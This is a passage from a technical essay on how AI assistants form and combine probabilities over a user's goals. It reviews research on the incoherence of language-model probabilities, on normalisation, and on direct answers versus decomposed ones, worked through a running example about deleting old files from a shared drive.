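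Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also prove a version of Good's theorem. It too assumes Bayesian updating, but scoring the intents from scratch after each simulated answer doesn't guarantee that the probabilities will follow Bayes' rule.

### Comparing goals in pairs

Ma and colleagues define an *open-universe assistance game*, which replaces the single fixed parameter θ of an ordinary assistance game with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change during the conversation. The payoff is the number of current goals that the assistant has satisfied. In their shopping example, the goal of getting ingredients for a vanilla cake leaves the set once they are in the basket, and "no dairy" can be added at any point. Exact inference over every sentence that might describe a goal is intractable, so they approximate it with a method called GOOD (goals from open-ended dialogue). They don't claim that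 GOOD is optimal or that its beliefs converge.

In one version of GOOD, a model compares candidate lists of goals two at a time and picks the one that better represents what the person wants. The winner gets two win points and the loser two loss points. If the model calls the lists equally likely, both get a win, and if it calls them equally unlikely, both get a loss. The belief in a list is then

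wins / (wins + losses)

The pseudocode first adds 1 to each count, so the result is the mean of a Beta distribution, a standard way to estimate a success rate from a few trials. In GOOD, a list is certain enough to act on if the mean is at least 0.85 and the variance is at most 0.02.

This number is the rate at which a list beats other lists, so it depends on which other lists are in the comparison. Every decisive comparison adds as many win points as loss points, so if all the lists take part equally often and none tie, their win rates average one half. The win rates therefore sum to 1 for two lists, 1.5 for three and 10 for twenty, whatever the person has said. Ties and uneven sampling change these totals a little. The lists can overlap, so several may be right at once and a total above 1 is not in itself an error. But a total fixed by the number of lists can't reflect how likely they are.

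Dividing each win rate by the sum of all the win rates doesn't produce a posterior either. With twenty goals and every pair compared, a goal that won all its comparisons would get a probability of 0.1, even if it was obviously the person's goal.

A comparison also discards the odds, which are how many times likelier the model rates one goal than the other. The drive example has one pair, and if the model picks space, the counts after adding 1 are 3 and 1. The belief in space is then 0.75, whether the model rates that goal slightly more likely or nearly certain. If the model instead output the odds for each pair, and these were consistent with each other, they would determine a posterior.

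GOOD compares only 30% of the possible pairs, so with twenty candidate lists, each takes part in about six comparisons. Without ties, a list passes both thresholds after three straight wins, but a list that has lost once needs eight wins. GOOD then gives all the lists, separated by whether they passed, to a model that chooses the next action, which can be further conversation. This choice doesn't explicitly take payoffs into account. The 0.85 threshold is the same whether the possible mistake is buying the wrong brand of sugar or emptying a folder, unless someone changes it. Ma and colleagues suggest adjusting the thresholds to the user's tolerance for risk.

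Another experiment tested the ranking alone on 30 multiple-choice questions. In one test, the 20 candidate "goals" were four rewordings of each of five answer options, and a method counted as right if it ranked any rewording of the correct option first. In the other, the ranking methods chose among ten candidates generated from the question, which might not include the correct answer. Two further methods answered without candidates, from the question or from a summary of it.

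| Method | Correct option listed | Correct option not guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 100% | 33.3% |
| Asking for the most likely goal | 58.9% to 63.3% | 32.2% to 34.4% |
| Asking for a distribution | 55.6% to 61.1% | 26.7% to 33.3% |
| Answering from the question or a summary | – | 33.3% to 36.7% |

The test had only thirty questions, but the gap in the first column is large. Models asked for a distribution over twenty candidates ranked a wrong answer first about four times in ten, while pairwise comparison never did. Comparing two options may be easier for a model than assigning probabilities to twenty. Pairwise comparison lost its advantage when the correct answer could be missing from the candidates, since a method can't rank a goal that isn't on its list.

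The dataset's name suggests that the questions were about science, and they were not about anyone's personal goals. The test also scored only the top-ranked wording. If every pair of wordings had been compared and the four rewordings of the correct option had ranked highest, their win rates would have been 1, 0.95, 0.89 and 0.84, which add up to about 3.7 for a single answer.

### Leaving the update to a separate program

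*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) gives the language model a much smaller role. Its assistant, CLIPS, helps a person in a puzzle with locked doors or in a simulated household. A separate program lists every goal the person might have, such as getting one of four coloured gems, and initially gives them equal probability. For each goal, a planner works out how the person and the assistant would reach it together. The program assumes the person may put a few of the planned steps into words, and writes those steps as a formal command, such as handing over the blue key. The language model, guided by examples of commands and matching sentences, then supplies the probability of the person's actual words given that command.

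Different commands could lie behind the same sentence, so the program adds them up:

P(words | plan) = Σ P(words | command) × P(command | plan)

The program multiplies each goal's weight by this figure and by the probability of what the person did, then divides the weights by their total. In the experiments, it went through every goal and plan, so the result was an exact Bayesian posterior under the assumed model of the person. This arithmetic makes the posterior coherent even if the language model's judgments are flawed.

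In the shared-drive example, one would ask the model how probable the words "the drive is nearly full" are from someone who wants old files deleted, and from someone who wants duplicates removed, rather than asking it what the woman wants. The probability of an exact sentence is tiny, perhaps three in a billion for the first goal and one in a billion for the second, but only the ratio matters. A ratio of three to one again turns the prior of 0.75 into a posterior of 0.9. The effects of typos and length that led Nguyen-Hien and colleagues to avoid token probabilities cancel out if they shrink both figures in the same proportion. If they shrink one more than the other, the posterior is wrong, even though it still sums to one.

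The program also excludes the assistant's own actions from the evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if the assistant counted them, it might infer from having stood still so far that the person was pursuing a goal that needed no help.

Exact arithmetic doesn't prevent overconfidence. CLIPS treats each utterance as independent evidence about the plan, but when a person repeats herself, the repetitions are rarely independent. If the woman mentioned three times that the drive was nearly full, the odds that she wanted to free up space would rise from 3 to 1 to 81 to 1, and the chance that she wanted only duplicates removed would fall to about 1.2%. An assistant with those beliefs would delete without asking.

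CLIPS also requires somebody to write down the goals, the possible actions and the form of the commands. That is feasible for four gems or a dozen household tasks, but much harder for everything people might want done with a shared drive. Although CLIPS has the most principled beliefs of the designs, it doesn't face the choice between acting and asking, because it can't ask questions. It picks the action with the lowest expected cost under its posterior.

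### Whether the beliefs are right

There is little evidence on whether these probabilities are calibrated or coherent, and most of it concerns whole systems. Ma and colleagues scored the top-ranked goal in their isolated test, and in longer conversations they had a language model judge whether each change to the list of goals was justified. Neither test measures calibration or coherence. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that scored sets of preferences may be poorly calibrated. They measured how many of a simulated user's breakfast preferences the assistant satisfied, and REVOIR did well while asking few questions. But that result depends on the questions and the cooking plan as well as the weights, so it can't show whether intents with a weight of 0.9 are right 90% of the time.

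Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that their program's inferences closely match those of human raters. When there is no record of a person's actual goal, agreement with human raters may be the best standard available, though the raters and the program could make the same mistake.

Dong and colleagues measured calibration but didn't test coherence. Their tasks have no known true distribution to compare with the model's whole distribution, so they checked how often the option to which the model gave the highest probability was correct. They describe the models as reasonably calibrated on animals and less so on diseases, perhaps because symptoms are noisy. Those two tasks concern facts. The third, flights, concerns preferences, and they plotted its results but don't discuss them.

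Calibration on the top guess wouldn't be enough for the drive assistant. Suppose a model assigns 0.90 to freeing up space, 0.09 to removing old files for privacy, which the deletion would serve equally well, and 0.01 to removing only duplicates. If the true probabilities are 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09, the top guess is perfectly calibrated. Asking would prevent an expected loss of 3.6, which is more than the loss of 3 from asking. But under the model's probabilities the prevented loss is only 0.4, so the assistant deletes the files without asking.

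## Goal probabilities that do not sum to one

When a developer asks a language model for the probability of each goal separately, nothing forces the probabilities to sum to one. The evidence on how far the totals are from one comes from forecasts, factual claims and text classification, and none of it concerns what people want.

Zhu and Griffiths asked four models from 2023 about 24 pairs of events. Twelve pairs were kinds of weather, such as rain and cold on a random day in England in 2025, and twelve were political or economic, such as Britain and Greece leaving the European Union. For each pair, the models gave separate probabilities for A, for B and for combinations such as "A or B". Zhu and Griffiths then added and subtracted the answers in ways that always give zero if the answers are coherent. Two examples are

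P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

When people answer such questions, the first sum averages about zero. The second, which has one more positive term than negative, is above zero, and sums with two extra positive terms are about twice as far above. All four models showed the same pattern. GPT-4's sums were closer to zero than GPT-3.5's, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 came closer than the 7-billion one, but none of the four models was coherent.

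One would expect this pattern if every judgment had a similar amount added to it, because these extra amounts cancel only when the total adds as many judgments as it subtracts. The probabilities in a list of goals are all added, so the extra amounts accumulate.

### Newer models

Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, tested seven models on uncertain claims, such as that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ. Each claim came with its negation, a more specific version and a more general one. On average across the models, the probabilities of a claim and its negation summed to less than 0.9 or more than 1.1 in 72% of cases. The figure for GPT-4o was 59%. Telling the models to think step by step hardly changed the average.

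The models gave the more specific claim a lower probability only 58% of the time. Freedman and Toni counted ties as failures, and models that favour round numbers probably produce many ties, so 58% may be further above chance than it looks.

GPT-5 did much better in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026), where it role-played 553 human participants from an earlier study. Each participant had judged how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win various states in the 2020 election. The two candidates' chances in a state should sum to 1, and so should the chances of the four possible results in a pair of states. GPT-5's totals were off by an average of 0.00004 for single states and 0.001 for pairs. The human participants' totals were off by 0.25 for single states and 1.25 for pairs, which is worse than the error of 1 they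 would have made by answering 50% to all four questions about a pair.

Yet in 18.8% of its judgments about two results together, GPT-5 gave the pair a higher probability than one of the results alone. In 18.7% of its judgments about "A or B", it gave a lower probability than it gave A or B alone. A list can therefore sum to one and still contradict the probability the same model gives a broader event. The error rates fell to 12.9% and 14.7% when the questions concerned the 2028 election and named no candidates, so exposure to the 2020 election result doesn't explain GPT-5's good performance.

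The set-up may explain some of it. Imannezhad and colleagues kept GPT-5's last seven questions and answers in the prompt, and asked all six questions about single states first. When GPT-5 estimated Biden's or Trump's chance in Ohio, it could see any estimate it had already given for the other. Imannezhad and colleagues expect memory to have only a minor effect, but they didn't vary it.

A model lacks that help when it answers each question in a separate chat. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) lists contradictions that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced this way. In one chat it gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and in another an 88% chance that China would not. It also gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of Donbass on a certain date and an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%. These examples are hand-picked, so they can't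 show how often such contradictions occur.

### Why two goals can pass the test and ten fail

Zhu and Griffiths explain their results with the *Bayesian sampler*, a theory of human judgment. As Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, in *Bayesian Inference Causes Incoherence in Human Probability Judgments*, describe it, the brain may not store probabilities at all, and may approximate them by drawing samples. Someone judging whether the woman wants space might call to mind N similar requests and count the number x in which the person wanted space. A handful of cases is weak evidence, so she combines the count with a prior centred on one half. The effect is the same as adding b imaginary cases in which the person wanted space and b in which the person didn't:

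judgment = (x + b) / (N + 2b)

If the underlying probability is θ, then x averages Nθ, and the average judgment is

(Nθ + b) / (N + 2b)

With N = 10 and b = 1, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.83 and a probability of 0.1 becomes 0.17. The two still sum to 1 because the adjustment towards one half lowers the first by as much as it raises the second.

With K mutually exclusive goals that cover every possibility, the θ's sum to 1, so the terms Nθ sum to N. Each judgment also adds a b, which makes the total

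(N + Kb) / (N + 2b)

The total is exactly 1 for two goals, whatever N and b are. With the same N and b, it is 1.08 for three goals and 1.67 for ten. A model that behaved like this would pass every check on a claim and its negation but still overstate the total for ten goals by two thirds.

*Surprisingly Rational* (2012), by Fintan Costello and Paul Watts, proposes a rival account with the same prediction, in which people recall past cases and misread some of them. If they misread a case with probability d, the average judgment is (1 − 2d)θ + d, which is the sampler's formula with d in place of b/(N + 2b). Costello and Watts also describe evidence that people's estimates for the parts of an event reliably add up to more than their estimate for the whole, that the gap grows with the number of parts, and that estimates for two exhaustive possibilities sum to 1 on average.

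For language models, the total of 1.67 is only a prediction. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested part of it on lists of three answers. The 160 items were questions about either how one sentence relates to another (it follows, it contradicts, or neither) or whether a medical abstract supports "yes", "no" or "maybe" as the answer to a research question. The models were Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model.

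Jev's three separate probabilities summed to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. The sampler gives that average if the pull, b/(N + 2b), is 0.14. It also implies that the probabilities of one label and of "either of the other two" sum to 1. Jev's sums averaged 1.004, which is a good fit, but the average was 1.05 when the second question was worded as "not X" instead of naming the other two labels. If the same pull applied to ten goals, their probabilities would total about 2.1.

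However, a sampler with a pull of 0.14 cannot give an answer below 0.14 or above 0.86, and a few of Jev's answers were 0.01 or 0.99. The formula describes Jev's averages but not its individual answers, so a developer couldn't safely invert the formula to correct individual answers.

Qwen3.8-27B doesn't fit the sampler even on average. When Li and colleagues read its probabilities off the first token of each answer, the three labels summed to 0.71, but a pull towards one half can only push that total above 1. When they asked the model to state its probabilities, the three labels summed to about 1.03 on average, while the total for a claim and its negation missed 1 by an average of 0.12. This is the reverse of the sampler's prediction, which is that the pair's total should be closer to 1 than the three labels' total.

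GPT-5's totals for four possibilities rule out all but a very small pull, at least when the model can see its earlier answers. Neither study tested more than four possibilities, so it is still unknown what separately judged probabilities for ten or twenty goals would add up to.

### The effect of splitting a goal

The usual repair is to *normalise*, or divide each number by the total. *Probability Contracts* (2026) normalises the token probabilities of the permitted answers and records their total first, so that any inconsistency stays visible. But normalised probabilities still depend on how somebody divided the possibilities into a list.

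*Support theory*, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, explains why the division matters for people. It holds that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

support(A) / (support(A) + support(B))

Breaking a description into parts brings more evidence to mind, so the parts together have at least as much support as the whole. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) describes a result by Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky in which people gave death from murder a higher probability when the question described it as being killed by a stranger or by an acquaintance.

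Suppose a developer splits the goal of freeing up space into three goals: making room for photographs, for backups and for new software. Deleting the old files serves all three equally well. When queried about each goal separately, the model assigns 0.5 to each of these three, perhaps because each sounds plausible, and 0.1 to the goal of removing only duplicates, under which deleting the old files would be harmful. These probabilities sum to 1.6, so normalising reduces the probability of the duplicates-only goal to 0.1/1.6 = 0.0625. The expected loss that asking would prevent falls from 4 to 2.5, which is less than the loss of 3 from asking, so the assistant deletes the files.

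Suppose the developer splits the harmful goal instead. The woman may want only duplicates removed because colleagues still use the old files, because an auditor will need them, or because they are the only record of a project. If the model gives each of these goals a probability of 0.06, their normalised total is 0.18/1.08 = 0.167, and the assistant asks.

| List of goals | Total before normalising | Harmful probability after normalising | Prevented loss | Choice |
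|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals | 1.00 | 0.100 | 4.0 | Ask |
| Harmless goal split in three | 1.60 | 0.0625 | 2.5 | Delete |
| Harmful goal split in three | 1.08 | 0.167 | 6.7 | Ask |

All three lists sum to one after normalising, and the woman is the same in each. In the second row, normalising itself causes the mistake. The model's original 0.1 for the harmful goal was correct, and an assistant using the raw numbers would have calculated a prevented loss of 4 and asked. Dividing by the total moved an error from the probabilities of the harmless goals, where it didn't affect the choice, to the probability of the harmful one.

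The sampler gives the same result for long lists. After normalising, its average judgments become

(Nθ + b) / (N + Kb)

This pulls every goal's probability towards 1/K, where K is the number of goals someone chose to list. With N = 10 and b = 1, a harmful goal whose true probability is 0.1 comes out at 0.167 on a list of two, 0.1 on a list of ten and 0.067 on a list of twenty. If all the other goals are harmless, the assistant asks when the list has sixteen goals or fewer and deletes when it has more. Milli and colleagues' advice to err towards a richer list therefore carries a risk when the probabilities come from separate judgments, because each harmless goal added to the list lowers the probabilities of the harmful ones.

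Li and colleagues measured a smaller effect from splitting than the example with three goals at 0.5 assumes, though they only ever split one possibility into two. On average, Jev gave 0.62 to a question that named two labels together and a total of 0.76 to the same two labels separately, an increase of about 22%. If splitting the goal of freeing up space raised its total by 22%, the harmful goal would fall to about 0.083, and the assistant would still ask. It would delete the files only if the harmless goals totaled more than 1.23.

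Their results also go against part of support theory. Under the theory, naming both labels in a single question should have given a higher probability than asking about "not X", as with murder by a stranger or an acquaintance. Instead, it lowered the probability by 0.05 in Jev and 0.06 in Qwen3.8-27B. For these models, the total seems to rise because the parts are asked about separately.

Li and colleagues also checked whether normalising separate answers gives the same probabilities as a single question that offers all three labels. After normalising, the average difference rose from 0.091 to 0.096 for Jev and fell from 0.131 to 0.085 for Qwen3.8-27B. They advise against treating separate yes-or-no probabilities as a distribution, which seems right even after normalising.

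Asking one question about the whole list of goals doesn't solve the problem, because the probabilities can still depend on how the list is divided into options. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) tested this by merging some of the options given to models that make decisions about images. The probability of a merged option should equal the sum of the probabilities of its parts, but it tended to be lower. Fine-tuning on correct answers raised accuracy by 5.8 points but increased the violation of this sum rule from 14.8 to 19.3 points, because the models became more confident on each question separately and gave almost no probability to a merged option they didn't pick. Temperature scaling, a standard calibration method that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme, reduced the original violation only to 14.6 points.

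If goals behave like these options, a developer who merges several harmful goals under one label, such as "she wants to keep some files", could remove most of an assistant's prevented loss. Splitting the harmless goals would also push the assistant towards acting.

### Goals that are not on the list

Normalising also gives a combined probability of zero to every goal that nobody listed. The woman might want the old files moved to an archive, or want to see what is on the drive before anyone deletes anything. Suppose the assistant sets aside 5% for such goals and assumes that deleting would be worth −40 under all of them. The two listed goals then share the remaining 95% in the same proportions as before, and the prevented loss is

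0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 40 = 5.8

Deleting is now worth 2.75 instead of 5, and asking is worth 5.55 instead of 6, so asking is ahead by 2.8 rather than 1.

Setting aside the same 5% would also correct the mistake caused by splitting the harmless goal. It raises the prevented loss in that case from 2.5 to about 4.4. Anything above roughly 1.3% would have been enough to make the assistant ask.

If too much probability is set aside for unlisted goals, the model's probabilities for the listed goals stop affecting the decision. Above 7.5%, the unlisted goals alone bring the prevented loss above 3, so the assistant asks before every such deletion. The payoff of −40 is also a guess. If the deletion would serve half of the unlisted goals, the 5% adds 1 to the prevented loss instead of 2.

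A language model may be a poor source for the 5%. "Some other goal" is a broad description, and support theory predicts that people will give it less probability than they would give the specific goals it covers if those were listed. The merged options in the image tests also lost probability. A better estimate would probably come from counting how often, in past requests, people turned out to want something that wasn't on the list.

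### Whether next-word predictors have to be incoherent

Since the larger models in these tests were usually more coherent, one might expect the problem to disappear with scale. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that it can't, because it comes from next-word prediction itself. His example has two mutually exclusive events, A and B, and a model that is unsure which of three sets of probabilities is correct:

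| Model's probability for the set | P(A) | P(B) | P(A or B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each row is coherent. But a model that always writes the likeliest answer will say 30% for A and 40% for B, as in the first row, and 30% for "A or B", because the other two rows both give that figure and have a combined probability of 0.6. These three answers violate additivity. At these prices, a bookmaker could sell the model $100 tickets on A and on B, buy one from it on "A or B", and make $40 whatever happened. Goldstein constructs a similar case for preferences, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and so would pay for a series of swaps that leaves it with what it had at the start.

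The argument assumes that the model writes its most likely answer or samples from its possible answers. It also assumes that the token probabilities are *semantically coherent*, meaning they reflect one consistent view of the claims behind the sentences. The model must also be unsure enough to give every set of probabilities less than half of its confidence, and the sets must agree and disagree in the right places.

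The proof therefore does not fully support the "never" in the title. A model that put nearly all its probability on one answer to each question could be coherent. Goldstein expects training on text to keep models uncertain, which is plausible for a model that only continues text but less plausible after post-training that rewards accurate probabilities. Under a penalty such as squared error, the best answers for the model in the table are the weighted averages of the columns, which are 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B". The first two sum to the third, and Goldstein agrees that a person with the same uncertainty should give these answers.

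A program could also get these averages from an unreliable model by asking each question many times and taking the mean. If Goldstein's assumptions held, this would remove the incoherence. Freedman and Toni did something close to this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, averaging the five most likely numbers weighted by their token probabilities. The probabilities of a claim and its negation still summed to less than 0.9 or more than 1.1 in 58% of cases for GPT-4o and 55% for GPT-4o mini. So these models don't have the semantically coherent token probabilities that Goldstein assumes for the sake of argument, and much of their incoherence must have another source.

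Goldstein's example also shows a weakness in Zhu and Griffiths' explanation. They connect language models to the Bayesian sampler by assuming that a model's most likely answer is close to the average of its implicit beliefs. In the example, the most likely answer for A is 30%, but the average is 21%.

Goldstein accepts that his proof doesn't apply within a single conversation. A model that can see its own 30% and 40% can add them and write 70% next, and GPT-5 produced its near-perfect totals under similar conditions. But this kind of consistency can preserve a bad first answer. If a model first gives 0.95 to the goal of freeing up space, it must give 0.05 to removing only duplicates to stay consistent, and the assistant deletes the files.

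The proof also doesn't cover the choices of an assistant that computes with the model's answers. Suppose a program collects the answers, normalises them, stores the result and uses it to calculate the value of each option. The stored probabilities sum to one, and because the program ranks options by a single number, its preferences can't be circular. Any errors in the answers, including the effects of splitting, still affect its calculations. If the program instead gets new probabilities from the model before each decision, it may use a different posterior each time, and its choices can then be circular.

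The profit a bettor can guarantee against such an assistant is a poor guide to how badly the assistant will choose. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures incoherence as the largest such profit for each dollar staked. If the assistant's beliefs about the drive are 0.9 and 0.2, the bettor is guaranteed 5 cents, yet the assistant makes the right choice, which is to ask. If they are 0.93 and 0.07, the assistant deletes the files instead of asking, even though the bettor has no guaranteed profit.

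## Direct answers that disagree with their own breakdown

A developer who wants to know whether the woman will be pleased if the assistant deletes her old files can get the probability from a language model in two ways. One is to put exactly that question. The other is to ask how likely each of her goals is and how likely she is to be pleased under each, then combine the answers. The *law of total probability* requires both routes to give the same number. If z stands for her possible goals, exactly one of which she has, and X is the event that she is pleased, then

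P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

where P(X | z) is the probability that she is pleased if z is her goal. In the drive example, deletion is sure to please her if she wants space and sure not to if she wants only duplicates removed. The breakdown therefore gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

The act-or-defer calculation adds up the value of deleting goal by goal. A simpler assistant might ask the model directly for the chance that deleting will please her, and delete if that chance is high enough. With the payoffs in the drive example, deleting beats asking when the chance is above 0.925. Suppose the model answers 0.93 to the direct question but its own breakdown implies 0.9. Neither number would look odd on its own, but the simpler assistant would delete the files, while the one using the breakdown would ask her first.

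### How far the two routes diverge

Potash measured this disagreement in seven recent models, in a single-author preprint from October 2026. The test questions concern invented facts, and none is about what a person wants. One asks whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. The prompt gives some base rates, the past records of three news sources and what each source now reports. The model has to infer whether a source called the Vigoum Gazette is careful or careless. The correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant's chance of closing is 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, which gives an overall chance of 0.307.

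Each model received the same 1,590 prompts, every one in a separate call. The *residual* is the log-odds of the direct answer minus the log-odds of the answer built up from the parts. Potash also asked some of the questions in three wordings, to separate the models' instability from lasting disagreement. All the columns here except the last are in log-odds:

| Model | Mean size of residual | Rewording noise | Persistent residual | Error against the truth | Reasoning tokens per answer |
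|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

The direct answer and the breakdown differ by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 6.1 for Claude Haiku 5.5. In the drive example, the assistant switches from asking to deleting only if the direct answer exceeds the breakdown by at least 0.32 in log-odds. Haiku's average residual is larger than this threshold, though its residuals can be positive or negative. GPT-6.1 Sol's average residual is a quarter of the threshold.

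Potash kept only items whose main probabilities were between 0.1 and 0.9, because answers close to 0 or 1 would pass the test too easily. But the drive assistant switches between deleting and asking when the probability of the harmful goal is 0.075. The results therefore don't cover the small probabilities that often matter most in such an assistant's decisions.

The rewording test separates two kinds of failure. If a model's residuals for one item are 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1 in the three wordings, they average zero and the model is merely unstable. If they are 0.3, 0.25 and 0.35, its judgments conflict however one asks. Potash estimates the noise variance σ² from how much residuals differ between wordings of the same item. An average over three wordings still contains a third of that variance, so the persistent part is

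persistent residual² = average of (item's mean residual)² − σ²/3

GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same mean residual. Most of GLM's comes from instability, so averaging several answers would reduce it, but much of Gemini's would remain. The 95% intervals for the persistent residual exclude zero for Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-6.1 Sol, though Sol's residual is much smaller. The intervals are wide because the estimates come from only 57 items, and the estimate of 0.00 for Opus is compatible with a true value of up to 0.14.

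Subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't correct the persistent part of the disagreement either, because it varies from item to item. The overall direction also differs by model. Haiku's and DeepSeek's direct answers tend to be slightly higher than their breakdowns, and Gemini's tend to be slightly lower.

### What makes the routes diverge

The disagreement nearly vanished when the prompt stated every probability in a short synthetic problem, with no model's mean residual above 0.055. It was larger when the prompt used words such as "usually" instead of numbers, but vague words were not the main difficulty. Six of the seven models had mean residuals of 0.11 or less on one group of verbal items, in which the model had to infer which of three faults a pump had and then judge whether it would soon fail.

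The hardest items asked about claims that combined several linked facts, each reported by sources of uncertain reliability. When the prompt used verbal descriptions, the mean residual on these items reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Haiku's was still 0.38 when the prompt stated every number. An assistant's task is probably closer to these items than to the pump example. The assistant may have to infer from a short request and a few remarks whether the woman's colleagues still use the files and whether she has thought about them.

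The probabilities that models gave separately for each possible value of an inferred cause nearly always summed to about one. Rescaling them to sum to exactly one lowered a model's mean residual by at most 0.07. So a model's probabilities for a list of goals can sum to about one, and the model can still contradict itself when it uses those goals to predict something else. However, the lists tested had only two or three entries.

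On another group of items, two wrong answers resemble a mistake that an assistant could easily make. These items asked what share of batteries would keep their capacity if somebody charged them slowly, regardless of which production line they came from. In the records, technicians had used slow charging mostly on batteries from one of the lines. On one item, DeepSeek answered 0.6735, the share among batteries that technicians had actually charged slowly, although its own breakdown gave the correct 0.605. GLM made the same kind of mistake about fast charging. The models' other answers on these items matched their breakdowns almost exactly.

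In the drive assistant example, suppose that 90 of 100 past users wanted space and 10 wanted only duplicates removed. Earlier assistants deleted the old files of 60 users in the first group and 2 in the second. About 97% of those 62 users were pleased, but only because the assistants had mostly picked the right users. For a new user about whom the assistant knows nothing more, the chance that deletion would please them is 90%. An assistant that used the 97% would put the prevented loss at 1.3 instead of 4, and would delete without asking.

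More reasoning did not make answers more coherent. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, but they also differ from the others in many other ways. It is fairer to compare the same model's answers to three wordings of the same question, and in that comparison the amount of reasoning had almost no correlation with coherence (between −0.08 and 0.13). A deliberate check, such as telling the model to work out the breakdown before answering, could still have an effect.

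### Which answer to believe

A large residual is a sign that something is wrong, and it can be computed without knowing the true answer. Potash found that within every model, larger residuals went with larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. When the residual was above 0.5, the average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when it was 0.1 or less, although GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus had only a few cases with residuals that large.

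Potash points out that part of this link is arithmetic, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. A small residual is weaker evidence of accuracy than a large one is of error, since both answers can be wrong in the same way. Even with residuals of 0.1 or less, the models' direct answers had average errors of 0.21 to 0.41.

A residual also doesn't show which of the two answers is wrong. Across all items, the breakdown was closer to the truth than the direct answer 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model. When the residual was above 0.5, the breakdown was closer 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku. A developer would have to check which method is more accurate for a particular model, and human goals often have no recorded answer to check against.

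In *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026) found a case where the breakdown did better than the direct answer. They repeatedly split a population's groups in two, asked models for an estimate for each group, and averaged the estimates, weighted by each group's share of the population. The overall estimate often changed with how finely they split the population, in several subject areas and across frontier models.

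Wolf and colleagues' closer study used persona prompting, where the prompt describes a kind of person and the model estimates how such people respond. Averages built from estimates for small groups often matched data from real people better than direct estimates for the whole population did. They call this the macro fallacy and suggest that the models contain information about the groups that doesn't reliably reach their overall estimates. This evidence is closer to human goals than the evidence about pumps and batteries, but it concerns populations, not one person's intention.

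The two studies don't necessarily conflict. A breakdown's accuracy depends on its weights, and in Potash's test the model had to infer them. When DeepSeek's two routes disagreed badly, its largest errors were in the probabilities of the hidden causes. A company that knows what share of its users are photographers, accountants or students can supply the weights and ask the model only what each group tends to want from a clean-up. That might give a better prior for the shared drive, but the assistant would still need to infer the goal of the woman it is helping.

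### Beliefs after an answer

The same law limits what an assistant can expect to believe after asking a question. Suppose it considers asking the woman whether she has finished with the old files, and expects "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1. Her answer wouldn't settle the matter. Half of the people who want only duplicates removed would say "yes" anyway, perhaps because they forget about their colleagues, and one in 18 of those who want space would say "no". By Bayes' rule, the probability of the harmful goal falls from 0.1 to 0.056 after "yes" and rises to 0.5 after "no". These average back to the starting belief:

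0.9 × 0.056 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1

They have to. The probability of an answer times the probability of a goal given that answer is the probability of both together, and adding this up over all the answers leaves the probability of the goal. In symbols,

Σ P(answer) × P(goal | answer) = P(goal)

An assistant that expects its probability for the harmful goal to fall on average, whatever she says, should lower it before asking.

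If q is the probability of the harmful goal, deleting has an expected value of 10 − 50q. That is about 7.2 after "yes" and −15 after "no", so after "no" the assistant would leave the files alone, for a value of 0. The average is 0.9 × 7.2, or about 6.5, which is 1.5 more than the 5 expected from deleting now. Asking reduces the value by 3, so this question isn't worth asking, though one that would settle her goal is.

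When a system asks the language model for a fresh posterior after each imagined answer, as Dong and colleagues do, nothing forces the average to come out right. Two small changes to the posterior after "yes" have large effects:

| Harmful goal after "yes" | Harmful goal after "no" | Average | Value after the answer | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.056 | 0.5 | 0.100 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.068 | 8.1 | 3.1 |
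| 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.158 | 3.6 | −1.4 |

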